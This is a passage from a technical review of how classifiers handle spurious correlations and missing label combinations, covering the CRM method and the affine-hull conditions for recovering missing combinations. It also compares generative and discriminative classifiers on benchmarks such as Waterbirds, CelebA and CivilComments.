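The last column matches the true likelihoods, although no training photograph shows a hat without a scarf. If all four combinations are equally common when the classifier is used, a classifier with these likelihoods predicts a hat whenever the hat cue is present, so it recognises 60 percent of hats worn without a scarf, up from 6 percent.

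### Which combinations can be recovered

Mahajan and colleagues describe the recoverable combinations with a concept they call the discrete affine hull. They write each combination as a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each label value that applies. In Waterbirds, the first two positions stand for water bird and land bird, and the last two for water and land backgrounds. A water bird on land is therefore (1, 0, 0, 1). If this combination is missing, one can build it from the other three:

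(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

In words, this is a land bird on land, minus a land bird on water, plus a water bird on water. The discrete affine hull contains every label combination that is a weighted sum of the training combinations, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative. If the energies are additive and the model has learned the training combinations perfectly, it is also correct for every other combination in the hull.

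With two labels, the hull is easy to find on a grid with one label's values as rows and the other's as columns. Any two training combinations that share a row or a column are linked. The hull contains every cell where a row and a column from the same linked group meet. The method cannot recover combinations outside the hull.

If everyone in a collection wears both a hat and a scarf or neither, the two combinations share no label value, so they are not linked and the hull contains no other combinations. A model could attribute any part of the difference between the two groups of photographs to either garment and fit the photographs equally well. A very strong shared cause can therefore make extrapolation impossible. Adding a third combination, such as a scarf without a hat, would make the fourth, a hat without a scarf, recoverable.

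The number of combinations needed grows slowly. For m labels with d values each, it is at least m(d − 1) + 1, which is 10 of the 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no labels. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that, for large d, drawing 2c(md + d log d) combinations at random makes all d^m recoverable with probability above 1 − 1/c. With five labels of 100 values each, roughly 20,000 of the 10 billion combinations would give a 90 percent probability of recovering them all.

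In simulations with additive energies and two labels of 10 to 50 values each, CRM predicted one label with about 90 percent accuracy after training on a fifth of the combinations. These results apply to combinations missing at random, but a shared cause removes combinations systematically. For instance, it may leave only outfits made up entirely of winter clothes or entirely of summer clothes. The observed combinations may then not all be linked through shared label values, even when there are many of them.

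*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for generating data. If the training environments change one factor at a time, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to the number of factors, while the number of new combinations the model can generate grows exponentially.

### Two training steps, without a model of the images

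One could estimate the energies by fitting a generative model of the images, but calculating Z would require summing probabilities over all possible images. CRM avoids this sum by training a classifier.

**Step 1.** A network produces one energy for each value of each label. The score of a combination is

−E(x, y) − E′(x, y′) + log p(y, y′) − B(y, y′)

where B is a bias that the network learns separately for each combination. Training minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss over the combinations in the training set. In the ideal case, B equals log Z up to a constant.

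**Step 2.** Training does not determine the bias of a missing combination, so CRM calculates new biases for all combinations:

B*(y, y′) = log of the average of exp(−E(x, y) − E′(x, y′)) / D(x) over the training images

D(x) is the sum of the exponentials of the step 1 scores over the training combinations. If step 1 has worked, D(x) is proportional to p(x), the probability of the image in the training data. An average over the training images gives common kinds of image more weight, and dividing by D(x) removes that weighting. The average then estimates the total of the numerator over all possible images, which is Z up to a factor shared by all combinations. The estimate is likely to be poor if few training images resemble the missing combination, because those few dominate the average.

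To make predictions, CRM replaces B with B* and the training label frequencies with the expected ones. Mahajan and colleagues assume that all combinations are equally common. Their code replaces a training frequency of zero with 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid an undefined logarithm. Unlike the pseudocount in GMTL, this number hardly matters, because it only keeps the missing combination out of step 1 and the new frequencies then replace it.

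Mahajan and colleagues prove one theorem for a generative model of p(x | y, y′) and another for CRM, and both cover the same label combinations. A joint discriminative classifier therefore gets the same extrapolation guarantee as a generative one if the energies are additive. The guarantee comes from that assumption, not from modelling the images, and it also requires perfect probabilities from step 1 and the correct label frequencies. Mahajan and colleagues did not build the generative version, so their experiments do not show which approach would work better with limited data.

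### Results with a combination removed

Mahajan and colleagues removed one label combination at a time from the training and validation data of five benchmarks, but kept it in the test data. The five were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift, which has photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. A sixth benchmark, NICO++, has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, and 23 of its 360 combinations were already missing from training.

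The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of missing combination and three training runs. Logit correction is the method of Liu and colleagues. Supervised logit adjustment is similar but uses the frequency of the main label given the auxiliary label.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
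| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 67.9 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 40.3 |

The paper's main results give 75.3 for supervised logit adjustment on Waterbirds, but its results for the four separate removals average 77.3.

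CRM scored highest on every dataset, but simpler logit adjustments achieve much of the same improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, CRM leads the best of these by 1.4 points, about the size of the standard errors. The NICO++ result is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.3 points for CRM. Supervised logit adjustment scored exactly 33 percent there in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group contains only a few test photographs.

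The results for CelebA are much clearer. When Mahajan and colleagues removed blond women from the training data, leaving men as the only blond examples, worst-group accuracy was 4 percent for ordinary training, about 21 percent for the two logit adjustments, 72 percent for group DRO and 73 percent for CRM. When they removed blond men instead, CRM reached 88 percent and the next best method 55 percent.

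Mahajan and colleagues also emphasise each method's lowest score across the removals. On Waterbirds this was 73.0 percent for CRM and 69.0 percent for logit correction, but these came from removing different combinations. CRM did worst when land birds on water were missing, where logit correction scored 72.0 percent and supervised logit adjustment 78.7 percent. The comparison of lowest scores therefore does not show that CRM handles the hardest removal better.

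CRM's advantage was larger with more labels. With glasses, hats and earrings as additional labels, CelebA has 32 combinations. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for the best competing method and 0.9 percent for ordinary training. CRM has a separate energy for each label, whereas the competing methods treated the four auxiliary labels as one label with 16 values, so they could not use what those values have in common.

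When a label combination is missing from training, replacing the label frequencies is not enough, and step 2 is also essential. When the researchers skipped it and used the learned biases instead of the recalculated ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7 to 55.7 percent on Waterbirds, from 81.8 to 58.9 percent on CelebA and from 58.7 to 30.4 percent on MultiNLI.

On CelebA, using the actual test frequencies instead of equal ones raised average accuracy from 91.1 to 94.3 percent but lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8 to 34.1 percent. TTLSA had the same kind of trade-off.

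*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares more than 5,000 trained vision models and proposes Attribute Invariant Networks, which handled new combinations significantly better than standard networks with few extra parameters. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) presents a method that builds a visual reference for each missing pair from images of observed pairs. On MIT-States, this reference was closer to the real images of the missing pair than a text-based reference was. Atzmon and colleagues found noisy labels in that dataset, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

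### When the labels interact

The additive assumption fails when the effect of one label on the input depends on the other, as in the blurred photographs that show only whether there is wool near the head or neck. Suppose wool is visible in 99 percent of photographs of people with a hat, a scarf or both, and in 1 percent of the rest. If nobody in training wears only a hat, the estimated effect of a hat is the difference between people who wear both garments and people who wear only a scarf. That difference is zero, because wool is visible in 99 percent of photographs of each group. The additive formula therefore predicts wool in 1 percent of photographs of people who wear only a hat, when the true figure is 99 percent.

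With two yes-or-no labels, one cannot detect this error from the training data, because an additive model can fit any three combinations perfectly, whether or not the labels interact. When labels have more values, one can partly check for the error by leaving out a combination that does occur, recovering it from the others and comparing the result with the real images. The experiments on removed combinations are a check of this kind, but success on one combination does not guarantee success on another. Waterbirds is also a favourable case, because the pasted birds and their backgrounds mostly occupy different pixels.

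Atzmon and colleagues give examples of interaction from ordinary language. White wine is yellow, and a small bear is larger than a large bird. They add that attributes such as "cute" or "comfortable" may have no distinct physical process behind them, in which case it is unclear what a model should carry over from one object to another.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an extrapolation is right, because the models may all make the same assumption about the missing combination. Sevi and Laulainen found that, in their materials data, disagreement among models trained without joint measurements did not predict which pairs of elements would have large errors.

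A few joint measurements can help considerably. Estimating an interaction with r unknown coefficients takes at least r measurements, and with m well-chosen measurements the expected squared error is proportional to r/m. Sevi and Laulainen used six candidate interaction terms that are zero whenever either element is absent. With 15 joint measurements, these terms gave a lower error than six generic ones for 98 percent of 60 element pairs, and the median error was a quarter lower. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to collect and label some examples of the missing combination, which may help more than many further examples of the other combinations.

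Some interactions can be extrapolated without joint measurements, but only under other assumptions. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study problems such as predicting the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone. In a simple version of their model, the response is g(x₁ + x₂ + noise), for doses x₁ and x₂ and a curve g. If g is not a straight line, the drugs interact. Because the noise is inside g, some patients who take one drug respond as an average patient would to a larger total dose. The spread of responses to single drugs can therefore be used to learn about parts of the curve that can't be learned from the average response.

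The proof requires the response to rise or fall steadily with the noise. If the noise is added after g instead, as in most regression models, the single-drug data do not determine the interaction. Šola and colleagues report successful predictions for drug combinations, although their neural networks do not enforce all the proof's assumptions.

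## Generative and discriminative classifiers compared directly

The corrections described so far change the label frequencies, and a discriminative network can use them as well as a generative one. Other studies test whether modelling the input protects a classifier even when nobody models the second label, which would be a different mechanism. Most of them compare a model of p(x | y) with a model of p(y | x) on a single label, and attribute any benefit to learning all the features of the input. As shown earlier, even a perfect model of p(x | y) contains the link between hats and scarves.

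### When the two kinds should differ

With unlimited data and a correct model, generative and discriminative classifiers reach the same p(y | x). *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes them as equivalent once the class frequencies are known, since Bayes' rule turns one into the other. If one does better, the cause must be limited data, a model that cannot represent the true distribution, or a difference in the label frequencies used for prediction.

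Ng and Jordan's classic 2001 comparison involves the first two causes. As *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) summarises it, they found that generative classifiers approach their final error rate with fewer examples, but discriminative ones have a lower final error rate. They compared naive Bayes, a generative method that assumes the features are independent given the label, with logistic regression, a discriminative method that doesn't need that assumption.

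A second scarf cue makes the assumption false. Suppose a fringe at chest height is also right about scarves 90 percent of the time, independently of the first cue among people with the same scarf label. When both cues are present, the correct odds of a hat are 2.08 to 1, just below the 2.125 to 1 for a photograph that definitely shows a scarf. Naive Bayes multiplies 1.81 by itself and gets 3.27 to 1, because it counts the same scarf twice. If the photograph also lacks a hat cue that is right 75 percent of the time, the correct answer is "no hat", but naive Bayes predicts a hat. More data would not fix this error. Logistic regression can represent the correct odds by giving each scarf cue less weight.

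*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) recounts that Xue and Titterington disputed Ng and Jordan's findings in 2008. In a workshop version of that study, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers, the standard networks for language, on nine text datasets. They used the same underlying network for every method and varied the training set from 128 examples to the full data. With 12 layers, generative models did better than a discriminative one when data were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. With one layer, they had no such advantage, and only the discriminative model kept improving with more data. A generative classifier may therefore need a fairly large network to learn well from few examples.

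### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested whether this efficiency also helps when the data change. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove artificial noise. To classify a photograph, they added noise, had the model predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put a class marker in front of each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that follow. They then chose the class that made the comment most probable.

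Three of their benchmarks, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, appeared in earlier sections. Camelyon consists of microscope images of tissue, with images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW consists of satellite images, and its test images come from a later period than its training images. Each cell below gives accuracy on data like the training set, then accuracy after the shift, in percent. The second figure is worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon, where it is accuracy at the new hospital. The middle column shows results for a discriminative method that samples each class of the main label equally often.

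| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal class sampling | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8; 32.2 | 90.8; 31.6 | 96.8; 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4; 50.5 | 94.1; 68.9 | 91.2; 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2; 78.3 | 95.2; 78.3 | 98.3; 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1; 27.5 | 39.3; 26.1 | 62.8; 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6; 53.3 | 90.1; 58.1 | 79.8; 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets after the shift. It also beat two methods that train a second network to focus on examples that are hard for the first. Ordinary training did much worse on Waterbirds than in Sun and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch and did not tune for worst-group accuracy.

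On Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW, the generative classifier was also more accurate on data like the training set. This suggests that it learned more from the available examples, which would help with or without a change in label frequencies. Camelyon is also a weak test of target shift, because slides from a new hospital look different.

### Class frequencies in the prediction rule

On CelebA and CivilComments, by contrast, worst-group accuracy rose but accuracy on data like the training set fell, by almost 11 points on CivilComments. About 89 percent of those comments are non-toxic, so labelling every comment "non-toxic" would have been more accurate than the generative classifier, which scored 79.8 percent.

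Different class frequencies could explain much of this. Li and colleagues give a general rule that multiplies p(x | y) by p(y), but their descriptions of the image and text classifiers leave out p(y). Choosing the class with the highest p(x | y) treats toxic and non-toxic comments as equally common. A classifier that does this will flag more comments as toxic, which helps on the rare toxic groups and hurts overall accuracy.

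The results for equal class sampling support the same conclusion. On CelebA, this simple change to discriminative training raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5 to 68.9 percent, almost the same as the generative classifier, with better average accuracy. On CivilComments, it produced more than half of the generative classifier's gain. On Waterbirds, it produced none, so class frequencies cannot explain the generative classifier's gain there.

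Li and colleagues also describe their classifiers as more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict on CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon. They saw a similar advantage on two other image datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30. Checking this for CelebA and CivilComments would require varying the assumed class frequencies for both generative and discriminative classifiers and comparing their worst-group accuracy at equal overall accuracy.

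### Tests of other explanations

Li and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results, including model size. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative image network. But larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the discriminative model was larger than the generative one.

The diffusion models also used images compressed by an encoder trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, accuracy after the shift rose from 90.8 to 93.8 percent on Camelyon but fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent on Waterbirds. So the encoder accounts for some of the gain on Waterbirds, though 61.7 percent is still almost twice the score of ordinary training. Pretraining a discriminative network on ImageNet improved its results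 on CelebA but did not close the gap with the diffusion models.

Another possibility is that predicting the text teaches a network better features, whichever way it then classifies. To test this, the researchers moved the class marker to the end of each comment, so that the network learned to predict the words without knowing the class, and then to predict the class from the words. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for the same network trained only to predict the class and 61.4 percent with the marker at the start. Modelling the input without the label did not help. This comparison still does not separate the effect of modelling p(x | y) from that of assuming equal class frequencies.

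Li and colleagues favour the explanation that the generative objective continues to give the network something to learn. On CivilComments, the discriminative network's gradients, which determine how much each example changes the weights, soon vanished for comments that fitted the spurious link, while the generative network's did not. But they note that a generative model can always make a single example more probable, so its gradients would persist even if it had stopped learning anything useful for classification.

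### When each kind wins on artificial data

Li and colleagues mapped the conditions in which each kind does better, using their artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature and about a thousand noise features. They trained LDA and logistic regression on 32 examples and varied the strength of the features:

- **Strong noise.** LDA usually did better both on data like the training set and after the shift, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples.
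- **Weak noise.** Logistic regression did better on both.
- **Moderate noise and a suitably strong spurious feature.** Logistic regression did better on data like the training set, and LDA did better after the shift.

LDA loses its advantage when the core feature is unreliable. The researchers place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first region of their map, CelebA and CivilComments in the third, and Camelyon on the boundary between them. They did this after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure the noise or the strength of the spurious feature in a real dataset. Readers therefore cannot yet use the map to choose a classifier.

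### The opposite result on text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found that generative classifiers relied more on shortcuts than discriminative ones. They object to comparing LDA with logistic regression because the two also differ in how they are fitted. A formula gives the LDA solution directly, while logistic regression requires an iterative search. They therefore used the same procedure to train two neural networks of nearly equal size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, called MADE, with 18,440.

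Their artificial data also contained a core feature, noise and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of data they tried. MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance as they added noise features. The results were similar when they compared two transformers.

These experiments control for the size of the networks but not for how well each can represent the data. MADE models each feature with a single bell curve, given the label and the preceding features. But for a given label, the spurious feature's distribution has two peaks, one for the 90 percent of examples that follow the link and one for the rest.

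If the peaks are narrow and lie at 1 and −1, the best single bell curve for the first class has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. A value of 1 for the spurious feature should give odds of 9 to 1 for that class, but the fitted curves give about 85 to 1. The core feature therefore has to outweigh far more evidence than it should, even with unlimited data. The generative transformer also used bell curves.

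This restriction could explain why more data did not remove MADE's reliance on the shortcut. It does not explain the effect of the noise, which follows a bell curve that MADE can represent. Limited data or imperfect training probably caused that effect, since a generative network has to estimate a distribution for every noise feature and small errors add up. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, noise mainly harmed the discriminative method instead. How a model is estimated seems to matter as much as whether it is generative or discriminative.

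Kasa and colleagues then created a shortcut in real text by having a language model rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or the style of Shakespeare. Each style was paired with a sentiment, and in the most extreme training set 90 percent of reviews followed that pairing. In the test data, style was random. Worst-group accuracy was close to zero for a generative classifier based on the language model GPT-2 and about 27 percent for BERT, which is discriminative.

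The researchers report an overall accuracy of about 90 percent for both models. This figure probably describes test data in which style and sentiment are linked as they were in training. It cannot come from test data with random styles if sentiment is roughly balanced, because almost every answer was wrong in one of the four similar-sized groups. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the researchers treat this experiment only as supporting evidence.

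### Two results on the same comments

Both groups tested classifiers on CivilComments and reached opposite conclusions. The next table gives Kasa and colleagues' results as overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. In the last column, GPT-2 processes the comment and then predicts the class.

| Model size | BERT | GPT-2, class first | GPT-2, class last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 30 million parameters | 91.7; 43.3 | 89.7; 27.1 | 91.6; 52.9 |
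| Large, 120 million parameters | 91.9; 42.2 | 90.0; 36.7 | 92.1; 54.0 |
| Pretrained | 93.0; 44.8 | 88.3; 32.8 | 92.5; 40.6 |

Only the middle GPT-2 column reports a generative classifier in the sense used here, and that classifier had the lowest worst-group accuracy at every size. Its overall accuracy was 88 to 90 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for the generative classifier of Li and colleagues. The two classifiers therefore seem to have made different trade-offs between accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on non-toxic ones.

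The way each study selected its models may have contributed. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its size, which favours models that do well on non-toxic comments.

The prediction rules may also have differed. Kasa and colleagues say that their rule assumes equal class frequencies, but the sum they print includes the probability of the class marker itself, which would reintroduce the training frequencies. Their smallest generative model, with about 3 million parameters, had an overall accuracy of 88.6 percent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Labelling every comment "non-toxic" would produce exactly these scores and the model's F1 score. A model that treated the two classes as equally common would be unlikely to label every comment the same way.

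The studies also disagree about whether putting the class last helps. Li and colleagues saw no benefit over a discriminative version of the same network. Kasa and colleagues saw gains of about 10 points over BERT with the medium and large models. However, BERT has a different architecture, and they trained the text models with one random seed. The loss of 4 points with pretrained models also makes the benefit look less dependable.

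### An earlier warning from image models

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues had already concluded in *Chroma-VAE* (2022) that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. In most of their tests, a classifier predicted the label from those numbers, so the combined system modelled the image but still predicted the label discriminatively.

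On coloured digits, the digit's shape predicted the label 75 percent of the time and its colour 90 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the link between colour and label, accuracy was 17.8 percent for an ordinary classifier and 13.2 percent for the hybrid. The theory predicts such low accuracy because colour gives odds of 9 to 1 and shape only 3 to 1, so the ideal classifier for the training data always follows colour and would score about 10 percent after the reversal.

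Yang and colleagues also tested a true model of p(x | y) on photographs of faces. They added a blue patch to 90 percent of the training photographs of blond people and to none of the others. When they moved the patch to people who were not blond, the generative classifier was 4.0 percent accurate and the discriminative one 4.5 percent. Every training photograph with a patch showed a blond person, so treating the patch as a sign of blond hair never caused an error in training for either classifier. Without any patches, the generative classifier was 61 percent accurate and the discriminative one 91 percent, which suggests that the generative one modelled faces poorly.

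Their own method uses the VAE to isolate the shortcut. It divides the list of numbers into two parts and trains a first classifier on one part, which tends to absorb the easiest cue. A second classifier then uses only the other part. On the coloured digits, this gave 72.4 percent accuracy after the reversal, close to the maximum of 75 percent for shape alone. The method depends on the easy cue being simple enough to fit in the discarded part. On chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3 to 57.8 percent but lowered average accuracy from 85.0 to 59.9 percent.

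### Generators reproduce the link

The link between hats and scarves can also appear in the images a conditional generative model produces. A perfect model trained only on hat labels would put scarves on 68 percent of the people it generated with hats and 32 percent of those without. Someone who changed the hat label and saw the share of scarves change might conclude that hats cause scarves.

Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, found this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN trained on CelebA with only hair colour as the label produced mostly women when given the label "blond". The imbalance was greater than in the training data, so the model had exaggerated the link between blond hair and being a woman.

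Li and colleagues generated images at several stages of training and saw blond men become more likely. They took this as a sign that their diffusion model was learning less of the link between hair colour and sex. But a correct model of p(x | y) would reproduce the share of blond men in the training data, so the change may only have corrected an early exaggeration of that link.

Adding generated images to the training data can make a classifier worse. Reddy and colleagues tested this on three sets of digits whose colour, texture or thickness was strongly linked to the label. On test data without these links, adding images from an ordinary conditional GAN lowered accuracy from 46 to 42 percent, 43 to 31 percent and 28 to 18 percent. Adding images that deliberately changed one attribute while keeping another fixed raised accuracy to between 66 and 92 percent, because these images supplied rare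 combinations of attributes.

A generative model can represent rare label combinations badly even when it receives both labels. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) studies this case, assuming that one label influences the other and that no hidden variable affects the labels and the output. If the paper's model learned p(x | y, y′) perfectly, it would need no correction when the label frequencies changed, but it trains on too few examples of rare combinations to model them well.

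Their method, DR-Diff, starts with a trained diffusion model and changes the target for further training:

new target = old prediction + η w (true noise − old prediction)

Here η is a step size and w is p(y) / p(y | y′), the weight that Makar and colleagues use to make the labels independent. If the old prediction is already right on average, errors in w do no harm. If the old prediction is wrong but w is right, the update moves the prediction in the right direction. This resembles "doubly robust" estimation in statistics, where an estimate is correct if either of two models is correct.

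The proof that the update reduces the error requires η times the largest weight to be below 2, so the researchers capped the weights at 1.9. The largest weight in the original season collection is 1.56, which is within the cap, but in the collection with only 10 mixed outfits it was 50, which is far above it.

In tests on artificial data, Sakurai and Yamanishi measured the distance between generated and true samples for rare combinations. On the harder dataset, correcting the original model reduced the median distance from 4.79 to 3.66, while a model trained from scratch with weights reached 3.77. On the easier dataset, the original model was about as good as the corrected ones.

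They also used generated examples to adjust a classifier that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam. The difference in false positive rates between white and non-white students fell from 51 to 44 percentage points. Reweighting the real examples reduced the difference to 15 points but raised the overall false positive rate from 76 to 88 percent. These figures come from a single run.

### One label or two?

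No published experiment seems to compare classifiers based on p(x | y) and p(x | y, y′) on the same data after the label frequencies change. The closest experiment is on image generation. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured digits and requested a particular digit in a particular colour in two ways. One method gave the model both labels, and the other combined p(x | digit) with p(x | colour), which works only if the two labels are independent given the image. The table shows how often the generated image had both the requested digit and colour.

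| Combinations in training | Both labels together | Single-label models combined |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All present, unequally common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

When the combinations were unequally common, the model of p(x | y, y′) was unaffected, while the single-label models did noticeably worse. When some combinations were missing, both kinds of model failed on many requests, consistent with the previous section. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) also concludes that diffusion models pass on spurious dependencies from their training data. But drawing a green 4 is a different task from recognising one, so these results do not show how much accuracy a classifier would gain from the second label.

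A direct test would train two pairs of classifiers on the same inputs, each pair consisting of a discriminative and a generative classifier. One pair would be trained with only the main label and the other with both labels. The classifiers within each pair would use the same assumed frequencies. With limited data, any difference within a pair would show what modelling the input contributes.
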